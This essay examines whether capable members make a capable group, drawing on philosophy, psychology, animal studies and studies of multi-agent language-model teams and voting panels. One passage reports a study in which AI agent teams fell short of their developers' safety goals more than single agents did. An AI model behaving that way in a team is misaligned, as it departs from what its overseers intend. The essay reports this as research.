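# Do capable agents make a capable group? Parts and wholes in collective intelligence

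## The inference from able members to an able group

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge together. The members may be people, animals, neurons, traders in a market or computer programs. A recurring question in research on all these groups is how far the members' abilities determine what the group can do.

Two cases show why the answer is not obvious. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes a 1954 experiment in which US Air Force crews of three worked on a problem together. A third of the crews whose gunner had already found the right answer chose a different one. In a study reported by Science News, an ant choosing alone among eight nest sites, four good and four poor, did no better than chance. A whole colony agreed on one of the good sites, even though each ant visited only one or two.

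The question now also arises for software. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean a language model with access to tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, through which it acts and observes the results. A multi-agent system is several such agents working on a task together. The company Anthropic built one for research questions. According to a description that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, one agent plans the work and then creates others that search for information at the same time.

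### Six premises

The everyday argument is that a group will be able because its members are able. The full argument needs much more than that one premise.

1. Each member is able.
2. Members do not all make the same mistakes.
3. The group brings together what its members know separately.
4. The better contributions prevail.
5. Working together costs less than it yields.
6. Members pull towards the same end.

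Therefore the group is able.

The six lines together make the conclusion reasonable, at least for most tasks. Someone who offers only the first line assumes the other five, and any of those can fail without any change in the members' ability.

Members of a group can share the same mistakes. Developers often make an AI team by giving different roles to several copies of one model, as the frameworks CAMEL and AutoGen do according to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). If the model tends to misread a certain kind of question, its copies will tend to misread it too, so a vote among ten of them carries little more information than a single answer.

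A group may also fail to use what one member knows, either because she never mentions a decisive fact or because the others disregard it when she does. The second is closer to what happened in the aircrews. In a military crew, the pilot ranks highest and the gunner lowest. When the pilot had the right answer before the discussion, about one crew in ten failed to adopt it, compared with one in three when the gunner had it. AI teams also fail to make full use of their best member, though apparently for a different reason. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert's performance, even when the agents knew which of them was the expert, because they compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's.

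Working together also creates burdens that an agent working alone does not have. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares AI teams with networks of computers and finds the same burdens in both, including exchanging messages, dealing with conflicting versions of shared work, and waiting for the slowest member.

Finally, members can have conflicting aims. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives the example of a cabinet whose ministers are all resolute. If they are resolute about different policies, the cabinet cannot reach a decision.

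### The fallacy of composition

The fallacy of composition is to infer, without a further reason, that a whole has a property because all its parts have it. This kind of inference sometimes works, since a chair is wooden if all its parts are wooden. But a chair made entirely of cheap parts may still be expensive, as designer chairs made of ordinary materials often are.

van Eemeren and Grootendorst propose two tests for telling the good cases from the bad. One is whether the property is absolute or relative. "White" is absolute, since one can see whether a thing is white without comparing it with anything, whereas "light" or "small" always involves a standard, and the standard for a machine differs from the standard for a screw. An agricultural machine built entirely from light parts is not a light machine. The other test is whether the property depends on how the parts fit together. Four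 triangles can make a larger triangle or a rectangle, according to the arrangement. Only a property that is both absolute and independent of structure passes safely from parts to whole. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for properties that do carry over from all the parts to the whole, according to the website Fallacy Files, is "expansive".)

"Able" fails both tests. It is relative, since we call a footballer world-class by comparison with other footballers and a team world-class by comparison with other teams. It also depends on how the members work together, since a team of world-class players who have not adjusted to one another is not even a good team.

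The reverse inference says that if no member is able, the group is not able either. It too runs from parts to whole, so it is the same fallacy with a negative property in place of a positive one. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, and their compound is table salt. Miehling and colleagues think this mistake is common in their own field: researchers who study AI models one at a time will underestimate what a system of fairly simple agents can do, and so underestimate its risks. (Arguing in the other direction, from a failed team to incompetent members, is a separate error, the fallacy of division.)

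Calling the inference fallacious means only that the premise does not guarantee the conclusion. The members' ability may still be good evidence about the group, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck assume that better members make better groups on average. The inference from weak members to a weak group also sometimes holds. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link* (2026) describes software teams whose members all ran on the same language model, with ten models tested and ten runs for each. Some of the models produced teams with what the study calls zero capability, and organisation cannot do much with members that weak.

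In the philosophy of science, *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) defends the claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. Its model is a network of scientists. At each stage, every scientist picks one of a fixed set of actions, such as testing a particular theory, and sees her own results and her neighbours'. Suppose one scientist tests the same theory for ever, whatever the results. Her method would be hopeless if she worked alone, but in a network with others who test the rival theories, her stubbornness may stop the community from abandoning a good theory after a run of unlucky results. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved that some precise versions of the claim are true and others false, depending on which of four criteria of rationality one applies. They conclude that someone who recommends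 a method to a community because it suits an individual needs to argue that its merits "scale up".

How often real groups succeed because of irrational members is a separate question. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the logical point but urge scepticism about the real-world examples, since people who look irrational individually may be cooperating.

Agents that behave well individually do not necessarily behave well as a team either. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares teams of AI agents with a single agent using the same model, which behaves as its developers intend when working alone. The teams did worse on safety goals in most tests, and the gap did not appear to narrow with more capable models.

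### Aristotle's case for the many

The hopeful view of groups is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*. In Book III, chapter 11, he asks whether the many or the few best citizens should hold authority in a city. He suggests that the many may together be better than the few, even though none of them is outstanding, just as a feast to which many people contribute is better than one that a single person pays for. He compares the assembled many to one person with many feet, hands and senses. He adds that they judge music and poetry better, because different people judge different parts of a work and together they judge the whole.

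Aristotle's reason is that each of the many has some share of virtue and practical wisdom, so he does not need every member to be fully able. His argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, that the group brings together what its members have separately. It also depends slightly on the second, since a feast is poor if every guest brings bread.

Aristotle also sees that combining good qualities is an achievement. He writes that an excellent person differs from an ordinary one as a painted figure differs from real people, because the painter has gathered into one figure beauties that are scattered in life, even though a real person's eye may be finer than the painted one. An excellent person already combines many good qualities, but those of a crowd's members still have to be combined somehow, and Aristotle does not spell out how. He also does not think this works for every crowd,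 because the same argument would then apply to herds of animals.

Aristotle considers the objection that only a physician can judge a physician's work and only people who know geometry can choose a geometer. He answers that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook.

Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, rejects the common modern reading of the passage as a defence of public debate. On his reading, Aristotle means a particular multitude, the arms-bearing citizens of a moderate constitution, who together have more experience than the best few but less understanding. Their advantage, he argues, comes from adding up their separate judgements, without discussion. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses*, an essay on the economics of AI, applies the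 hopeful view to groups of specialised agents in which one drafts a design, another attacks it and a third checks it against the law. Such groups are much more organised than a crowd of citizens whose opinions are added up.

### Pooling answers and working together

The disagreement over Aristotle depends on the distinction between aggregation and interaction, which matters for every kind of group. Aggregation is a rule that turns members' separate answers into one, such as a vote or an average. Interaction is exchange between members before the group has fixed its answer. A group can have either without the other. Interaction is riskier because it can spread errors as easily as it corrects them.

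Psychologists separate the effects by using a nominal group, which is the same number of people working apart, whose results the experimenter pools afterwards. In brainstorming studies, members of a nominal group write down ideas in separate rooms, and the experimenter merges the lists and removes duplicates. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that groups brainstorming face to face hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups, and that their ideas are no better on average. The main reason is that only one person can talk at a time while the rest wait.

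Hackman, Weiss and Brousseau (1974), in *Effects of Task Performance Strategies on Group Performance Effectiveness*, read the evidence of their day as showing that on most tasks interacting groups do worse than pooled individuals, and they tried to find out when discussion helps. They put 144 Yale students into groups of four and gave each group 35 minutes to assemble electrical components worth as much money as possible. In half of the groups, every member received the same list of orders. In the other half, the lists differed and each left out one of the four kinds of component, so members had to share information to do well. Some groups had to spend the first five minutes planning, others were told not to waste time on discussion, and the rest received no instruction. Planning helped when the lists differed, while the instruction to skip discussion helped when they were the same. The experiment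 was small, with six groups in each combination of list and instruction, but it makes sense that discussion is worth the time when members have information to give each other. Groups without instructions did not discuss strategy of their own accord with either kind of list, and they did worst.

A related distinction is between a crowd and an organised team. van Eemeren and Grootendorst contrast unstructured wholes, such as the peas in a tin, with structured ones, such as a machine or a football team. Rearranging the voters in a crowd doesn't change the count, but a football team plays differently if its goalkeeper and striker swap positions. A team can therefore fail in ways a crowd cannot, by having the wrong member in a role or two members doing the same job, but it can also do things that no vote could.

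### What the task requires

How much good members do a group depends, too, on what it is trying to do. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, held that a group's results depend on its task, its members' resources, their motivation and their coordination. The psychologist's later classification of tasks, from 1972, includes three types that most of the subsequent research has used. They differ in how individual performances combine. Suppose that three members would score 9, 6 and 3 on their own:

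| Type of task | Example | What sets the group's potential | Potential of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Pulling a heavy weight | The sum of the members | 18 |
| Disjunctive | Solving a problem and handing in one answer | The best member | 9 |
| Conjunctive | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The weakest member | 3 |

Group size affects each type of task differently. On an additive task, doubling the number of equally good members doubles the group's potential. On a disjunctive task, if each member has a chance p of success and the members succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n members succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one half, two members have a 75 percent chance and three have 87.5 percent, but a twenty-first member adds less than one in a million. On a conjunctive task every member has to succeed, and under the same assumptions the chance of that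 is pⁿ. If ten able climbers each have a 90 percent chance of getting past an overhang, the chance that they all do is only about 35 percent, so the party will probably fail.

The climbers also show that the second premise does not help on every task. Independent mistakes are useful when one good answer is enough, but harmful when one member's failure makes the whole group fail. If the climbers' failures were perfectly correlated, so that on a given day either all or none of them could pass the overhang, the party would succeed 90 percent of the time.

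These potentials assume that the group uses its members as well as the task allows. On a disjunctive task, the group still has to recognise the best answer, which is easy when a correct solution is obvious once proposed and much harder otherwise. On a conjunctive task, a group that can divide the work may do better than its weakest member, for example by sending the best climbers ahead to fix ropes for the others.

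Steiner's equation covers the shortfall. Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, writes it as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses.

Process loss is the part of a group's potential that it loses through poor coordination or weak effort. In an early result on pulling, which Ingham and colleagues (1974) trace to a summary from 1927, people in groups of eight pulled at 49 percent of their average individual ability, so the group pulled about as hard as the combined force of four people pulling individually.

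In this form, the equation does not allow a group to exceed its potential, which is a limitation because members may think of things together that none of them would have thought of alone. Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains in 1975. Gains and losses can occur in the same conversation. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) illustrates this with AI agents discussing a deductive reasoning puzzle. Discussion can correct agents who began with a wrong answer, but it can also lead others to abandon a right one. It improved on the average member more often than it preserved the best member's answer.

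## What a group must beat to count as more capable than its members

Whether a group is more capable than its members depends on which of their results one compares it with. A group that does better than its average member shows weak synergy. A group that does at least as well as its best member shows strong synergy. The relative synergy gap measures how far a team falls short of that:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

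A gap of zero means that the team matched its best member, and a negative gap means that it did better.

Three other comparisons pool the work of members who have not talked to each other. The first is a vote on their separate answers, and the second is a nominal group's result, such as the merged list of ideas in a brainstorming study. The third is pass@n, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct. On a problem with a single right answer, pass@n is the score of a nominal group that always submits the right answer if any member has found it.

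These comparisons can give different results for the same team. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, four different language models answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, first alone and then after four rounds of discussion.

| What the researchers scored | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average member | 67.3% |
| Vote without discussion | 73% |
| Team after discussion | 76% |
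| Best member | 78% |
| At least one member correct | 88.8% |

The team beat its average member and the vote, but not its best member. Its relative synergy gap was 2.6 percent, which is too small to mean much on 100 questions.

"Best member" is also ambiguous. It can mean the model with the highest total score or whichever model does best on each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, the team scored 28 percent and its strongest model 29 percent, while at least one model was right on 47.5 percent of the questions. In relative terms, the team fell short by 3 percent under the first meaning and 41 percent under the second. The study's range of 6.3 to 41.1 percent for such tests uses the second meaning, so it does not show that teams fell that far behind their strongest model. The range also comes from teams that did not know which member was the expert.

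Even the first meaning sets a slightly unfair standard if one picks the best member after seeing the scores. Suppose four identical agents each have a 50 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The highest score will average about 55, by luck alone.

### Five agents and a yes-or-no question

A vote and pass@n can be very far apart. Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

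10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32.

At least one agent is right unless all five are wrong:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

A single agent scores 40 percent, the vote scores 32 percent, and pass@5 is 92 percent. The vote does worse than one agent because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The 32 and 92 percent figures depend only on the agents' answers before they talk, so they can't show whether talking would help. About 60 percent of the time, one or two of the five have the right answer and the majority is wrong. The group's score could approach 92 percent if those one or two can show the others why they are right, but it will stay at 32 percent if they give in to the majority. The score could also fall outside that range, since agents in a correct majority can change their minds during discussion, and five mistaken agents can reach a correct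 answer that none of them started with.

### Brainstorming and the nominal group

The nominal group became a standard comparison through research on brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and avoid criticism. In 1957 he claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this a year later by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Together, four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas as a real group. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups outperformed real groups in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

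Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for this. People in groups might leave the work to others, fear the others' judgement, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. Psychologists call the last of these production blocking.

The first experiment tested whether people in groups produce fewer ideas because they leave the work to others. Forty-eight German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest how relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers" could improve. Half of them expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas separately, which should remove the temptation to make less effort. In this condition, real groups of four produced 32 ideas on average and nominal groups produced 84. When the boys expected a joint assessment, the averages were 24 and 65. Individual assessment made people work harder, but most of the difference between real and nominal groups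 remained. The average idea was about as good in both kinds of group. Fear of judgement was no better an explanation. In a later experiment, people who expected judges and fellow students to evaluate them produced fewer ideas, but the advantage of working alone did not change significantly.

To test production blocking, the researchers made people wait for each other to speak without putting them in a room together. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their "group" was speaking, and they were allowed to talk only when nobody else was.

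| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Real group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on, free to talk at any time | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, and whether people could hear the others made no significant difference. There were only three groups in each condition, but the effect is very large. A simple shortage of time does not explain it, since talk filled only 73 percent of the real groups' sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so they stop developing new ones while they wait. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of this research, also treats blocking as the major cause.

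How capable a group looks here depends on the comparison. The students who worked alone produced at least 26 ideas each, so a real group's 56 would probably look impressive next to one person's list, and it looks poor only next to the lists of four people. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the nominal group technique, a practical method for countering the losses of brainstorming groups, in which members generate ideas independently before they discuss them.

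### When real groups win

Real groups do beat nominal groups on some tasks. In *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022) gave 25 captive marmosets (small South American monkeys) four food puzzles of increasing difficulty. The animals faced some puzzles in their own group and others alone, with up to ten five-minute sessions for each. The researchers then pooled the results of animals tested alone into "virtual groups", another name for nominal groups.

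The odds that a marmoset solved a given puzzle at least once were about 7.5 times as high in a real group as alone, although the uncertainty is wide (from 2 to 26 times). In the hardest puzzle, a marmoset had to remove a stick, pull a slider and then pull up a string with food on the end. Eight animals in real groups solved it 51 times in total, while only two of the animals tested alone solved it, once each.

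The real groups also opened more devices than the best solitary animals, which is a harder test than beating the nominal group. But they did not find their first solution significantly sooner than those animals. Much of their advantage seems to have come after the first success. In the 30 seconds after one animal opened a device, the others spent more time working on theirs than in the 30 seconds before. Sehner and colleagues also found that company made the animals less afraid of new objects, but this did not predict which animals succeeded.

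Two differences from brainstorming probably explain the opposite results. Marmosets can work at the same time, on several devices or even on the same one, so none has to wait for a turn. A marmoset group also gets credit each time a member repeats a solution, while a brainstorming group gets none for repeating an idea.

### AI teams against human teams

A team can also beat another kind of team, but this is little evidence that teamwork helped. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams. The teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, including plastic waste and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". A language model rewrote every idea in the same plain style, and then five human judges rated novelty and usefulness without knowing where the ideas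 came from. Creativity was the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations that came almost entirely from novelty.

Single agents, however, already scored between 0.253 and 0.306. For the three models tested both alone and in teams, a single agent achieved about 70 to 80 percent of the best team's lead over humans. Each model's best team design still did significantly better than the model alone, which is evidence that teams can beat one agent, but that design was again chosen as the highest scorer among several.

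The study also included something close to a nominal group, in which agents generated and rated ideas without discussing them. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, these agents scored 0.212, compared with 0.308 for teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. With o3-high, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the score without discussion was 0.322, and no form of discussion raised it above 0.345. Discussion therefore clearly helped GPT-4.1 but hardly helped o3-high. Hu and colleagues adjusted statistically for the amount of text the agents generated, but they did not give independent agents the same budget as a team.

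The study did not test people working alone, so it cannot show whether the human teams did better or worse than their members would have done individually. The brainstorming experiments give some reason to suspect that the teams did worse.

### Making the budgets equal

A team of AI agents often writes many times as much text as a single agent would, and the same amount of text could have gone into more independent attempts at the task. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing a team's performance by the best performance that a single agent achieves with the same total budget. They count a ratio above 1 as real collaboration. But a researcher who tries only a weak method for the single agent will underestimate its best performance and get a ratio that is too high.

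He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, take a different approach, which they call the equal-budget ladder. It applies to groups whose members all run the same model, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model as independent agents, each with the information that one member of the group has. Record the average number of tokens that an agent generates, c₁. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
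2. Count the tokens k that the group generates and divide: n_B = k / c₁. This is the number of independent agents that the group's budget would pay for.
3. Compare the group's accuracy, Y, with that of independent agents. V(n) is the accuracy of a majority vote among n of them, and T(n) is their pass@n.

If an independent agent writes 5,000 tokens and a group of four writes 40,000, the group has to compete with eight agents, not four. It can reach three levels:

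- Level 1, Y > V(1): it beats a single agent.
- Level 2, Y > V(n_B): it beats a vote among as many agents as its budget would pay for.
- Level 3, Y > T(n_B): it beats the pass@n of those agents.

A group has to pass the levels in order, with a statistical test at each. The order matters when the vote is worse than one agent. With the five agents from the yes-or-no example, a group that scored 35 percent would beat the vote but would not beat one agent alone, so it would not reach level 1.

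The paper's Proposition 1 explains why level 3 is so demanding. Let p_x be the chance that an independent agent answers question x correctly. All n agents fail on that question with probability (1 − p_x)ⁿ. Averaged over the questions, this gives

T(n) = 1 − E[(1 − p_x)ⁿ],

where E stands for the average. T(n) never falls as n grows, but each extra agent adds no more than the one before. It also depends on how ability is spread over the questions. If agents have a 40 percent chance on every question, T(5) is 92 percent. If they always solve the same 40 percent of the questions and never the rest, T(5) is only 40 percent.

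The second part of the proposition is that no rule for selecting among n independent answers can be right more often than T(n). If all the answers are wrong, the selected answer is wrong too, however much information the rule uses about the agents' confidence or reasoning and however good a judge it relies on. So the rule can be right only when at least one agent is right, and T(n) is how often that happens. A majority vote is one such rule, and a single agent cannot do better than T(n) either, so a group that beats T(n_B) has also passed the first two levels.

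By the third part, T(n) is at most n times the accuracy of one agent. If a single agent is right 5 percent of the time, eight agents have a pass@8 of at most 40 percent, which leaves a group plenty of room to do better. If a single agent has a 70 percent chance on every question, pass@8 is above 99.9 percent, so any group could beat it by less than 0.1 percentage points. This fits the experiments, in which groups did best against pass@n when members shared facts that the others lacked.

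He and colleagues conclude that a group above pass@n must have found correct answers through what its members exchanged. That goes somewhat further than the proposition, which covers only selection among separate, complete attempts. A single agent that uses the whole budget on one long attempt might also beat pass@n. Fan and colleagues' ratio would account for this if the researcher gave the single agent that option. He and colleagues include related checks, such as an agent that answers four times in sequence. Their budget also counts only the text that agents write, so n_B understates the compute used by a group whose members read much of each other's work.

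### Recognising the right answer

Pass@n has a more basic limit as a standard, because it assumes someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, their pass@5 is 97 percent, but nobody could learn the answer from them.

Falling short of pass@n therefore matters more when a reliable check exists. If a program can test each attempt, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, independent agents will achieve their pass@n, and the members of a group that scores lower would have done better working independently. If there is no such check, as with most business or policy decisions, independent agents can't reach pass@n either. A group that beats both its best member and the vote may then be the best option available, even though it fails at level 3.

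The same problem affects nominal groups in brainstorming. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, the nominal groups that expected individual assessment produced about 13 good ideas, compared with 3 for the real groups. But those 13 were among 84 ideas, and someone would still have had to pick them out.

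## Voting and averaging: when many judgements beat one

A group that cannot check its members' answers can still vote on them or average them. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter. His jury theorem has three premises:

1. There are two options, one of which is correct.
2. Every voter has the same chance p of choosing the correct one, and p is above one half.
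3. The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

Under these premises, the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows, and it approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, it is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
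|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The theorem works because the share of correct votes settles near p as the group grows. If p is 60 percent, the majority is wrong only when that share falls below 50 percent, which happens quite often among 11 voters and rarely among 101. For the same reason, if voters are usually wrong, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

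Voters do not all need the same accuracy. Dietrich and List (2026) write in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the group still approaches certainty if its members' average accuracy is above 50%. Independence is much harder to do without. Voters can lose it by watching each other or, even if they never communicate, by relying on the same sources.

### Galton's ox

The statistician Francis Galton published the best-known case of pooled estimates in *Nature* in 1907. About 800 people at an English agricultural fair had estimated the weight of an ox. Their median estimate (the middle one in order of size) was 1,207 lb, and the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Dietrich and List describe this error of 0.75 percent as far smaller than the average person's.

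The median is closely related to a majority vote, since it is the only value that one majority considers not too low and another considers not too high. Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to the median, provided that members judge independently and each has a less than even chance of overestimating and a less than even chance of underestimating. The median is also harder to distort than the mean. A few guesses of a million pounds would not have changed Galton's result, and nobody could have pulled the median towards her own estimate by exaggerating.

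Neither rule removes an error that everyone shares. If independent estimates have variance v around a value that is wrong by b, the mean of n estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + v/n.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. If every visitor had believed a notice that overstated the weight by 100 lb, the average of 8,000 guesses would have been no better than the average of 800.

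Galton's crowd may also have been unusually successful. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the mean or median forecast was often only modestly better than that of a forecaster picked at random.

### The effective number of judgements

Suppose that n judges each make errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average error then has a term v for each judge and a term rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

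[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If 25 judges have errors with a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 25/13, or about 1.9, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so no number of judges with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

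The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how accurate a vote will be. Suppose that 80 percent of questions are ordinary and each voter has a 70 percent chance of getting them right, while 20 percent are misleading and each voter has a 20 percent chance. A single voter is right 60 percent of the time, as in the first row of the table. But 101 voters will get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so they score 80 percent instead of the 98 percent that independent voters would score. The correlation of errors across the questions is 1/6, which caps the effective number of voters at six. Even seven independent voters with 60 percent accuracy would score 71 percent, so using the formula to predict the vote's accuracy would give too low a figure here. The share of questions that mislead most voters limits how accurate the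 vote can be.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

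*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that question difficulty doesn't fully explain that trend. Difficulty could matter because accurate models err mostly on the hardest questions, where they may all choose the same wrong option. The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Mistakes still became more similar as capability rose, while harder questions increased the similarity only slightly.

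*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer models as judges that picked the better of two AI responses. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20 and they were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges.

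Two other results suggest the opposite. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. It used 62 tasks, so the figure for any one pair is imprecise. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, weaker open-weight models failed most alike and Claude Opus 4.7 had the most distinctive failures. But its measure of overlap does not seem to adjust for accuracy, and models that fail often will overlap more by chance. The larger studies make it fairly likely that stronger models make more similar errors, at least on multiple-choice questions, but there are probably exceptions.

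Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. How differently the models write may be a better guide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the open-ended responses of 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saved by storing two responses together. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs whose texts differed most in structure still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

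Error correlations from different studies are not always comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1 and the same for every model. By that measure, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

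### What happened when models voted

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models' vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for simulated independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

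Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar vote among 15 models, shown in the last row below.

| Task | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with different sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Picking the better of two AI responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |
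| Questions on Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In the first row the average model scored about 67.5 percent, so the vote showed weak synergy. But in four of the five rows the vote did worse than the best model, and most of these differences are too large to be explained by choosing the best model after seeing the scores. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the legal questions. This did not help the vote, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Kohli also gave more accurate models more weight, but this hardly helped.

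A more independent panel can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined the five small models with six leading ones, the panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its vote was right 91.5 percent of the time. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but its vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, the same three models averaged 71 percent individually, and their vote was right 68 percent of the time.

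### What happened when models' estimates were averaged

Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had been independent and free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

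The 30 answers were independent in one sense, since they scattered randomly around the model's typical answer to a question. But that typical answer was usually far from the truth, and averaging does not reduce that error (the b in the formula above). Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of one model, but no mixture was more accurate than the best single model.

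Pooling worked better in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks. On all eight tasks, the mean of 30 answers, ten from each model, was closer to the truth than the average single answer. On five tasks, one model's own mean was closer still, but that model was Claude on two and Gemini on three, so a user could not have known which to trust.

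One of their tasks was to estimate the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. The reference answer is $450 billion. The pooled mean was 72 percent too high because some answers were enormous. The pooled median was $500 billion, only 11 percent too high, so Galton's choice of the median would have given a better estimate here.

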